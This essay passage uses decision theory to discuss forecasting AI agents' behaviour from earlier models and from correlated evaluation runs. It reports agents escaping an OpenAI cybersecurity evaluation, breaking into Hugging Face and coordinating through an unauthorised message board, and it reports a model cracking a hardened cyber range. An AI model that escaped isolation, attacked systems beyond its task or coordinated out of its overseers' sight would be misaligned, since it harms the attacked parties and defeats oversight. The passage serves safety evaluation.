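OpenAI's three models also illustrate the risk of forecasting a new model from its predecessors. The attack rate in AISI's simulations rose with each model, so a company that expected each to behave like the one before would have underestimated the rates for both Sol and Astra. Extending the trend might have predicted Astra's rate better, but two earlier models are very little evidence for a trend, and in OpenAI's office tasks the rate of serious flags fell from Sol to Astra.

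Capabilities can change just as abruptly. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended, letting them reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

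GPT-6.2 Astra was assigned to solve Zero Energy, so the result doesn't show what it would choose to do without being asked. But a model's record can make it look restrained when it only lacked the skill. AISI's percentages count only completed attacks, so a successor that is equally willing to attack but more capable will have a higher rate.

A new model has no earlier runs, so the company has to use records of older models. Under EDT, the agent's choice then matters only to the extent that it is evidence of how those older models behaved. The new and older models may have much in common if they share training data, or if one is a modified copy of the other. Under FDT, the choice matters only if the older models ran the same decision procedure, or one similar enough to count. A change from 6.3% to 29.2% on the same tests suggests that successive models can choose quite differently.

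AISI thinks that past incidents are a valuable guide to what a new model might do, and it modelled its simulations on them. It adds that a full assessment also requires finding failures that no earlier model has shown, and calls this an urgent open question. There is no base rate for a type of behaviour that nobody has seen.

### Twelve hundred agents and one attack

Agents in the same setting may make different choices, and a large number of runs may give a company less information than it would expect. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

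About 58% of the agents joined. Someone who knew only that an agent had taken part in this evaluation could have predicted that it would join and been right slightly more often than with a coin toss. Two agents picked at random would have made the same choice only 51% of the time, so the shared setting clearly didn't determine what each of them did. The count alone can't show whether they differed because of random draws, because they had read different things or because they were working on different parts of the evaluation.

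The 58% figure is also not a good estimate of how often such an agent would attack on its own. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but METR found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Some may have attacked because others already had. If so, the total depended heavily on what the first few agents did, and another 1,200 agents might have included far fewer attackers or far more.

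If the correlation between any two agents' choices were only 0.1, the 1,200 runs would provide about as much information about the underlying rate as 10 independent runs. A company that treated them as 1,200 independent observations would calculate a margin of error of about three percentage points, when it should be about 30.

Communication also changes what the theories recommend. In the example with Astra and Sol, an agent couldn't influence any other run's choice, but an agent that posts to a shared board can persuade others to join an attack or stay out of it. If the agent wants them to stay out, even CDT gives it a reason to consider how its own choice will affect theirs.
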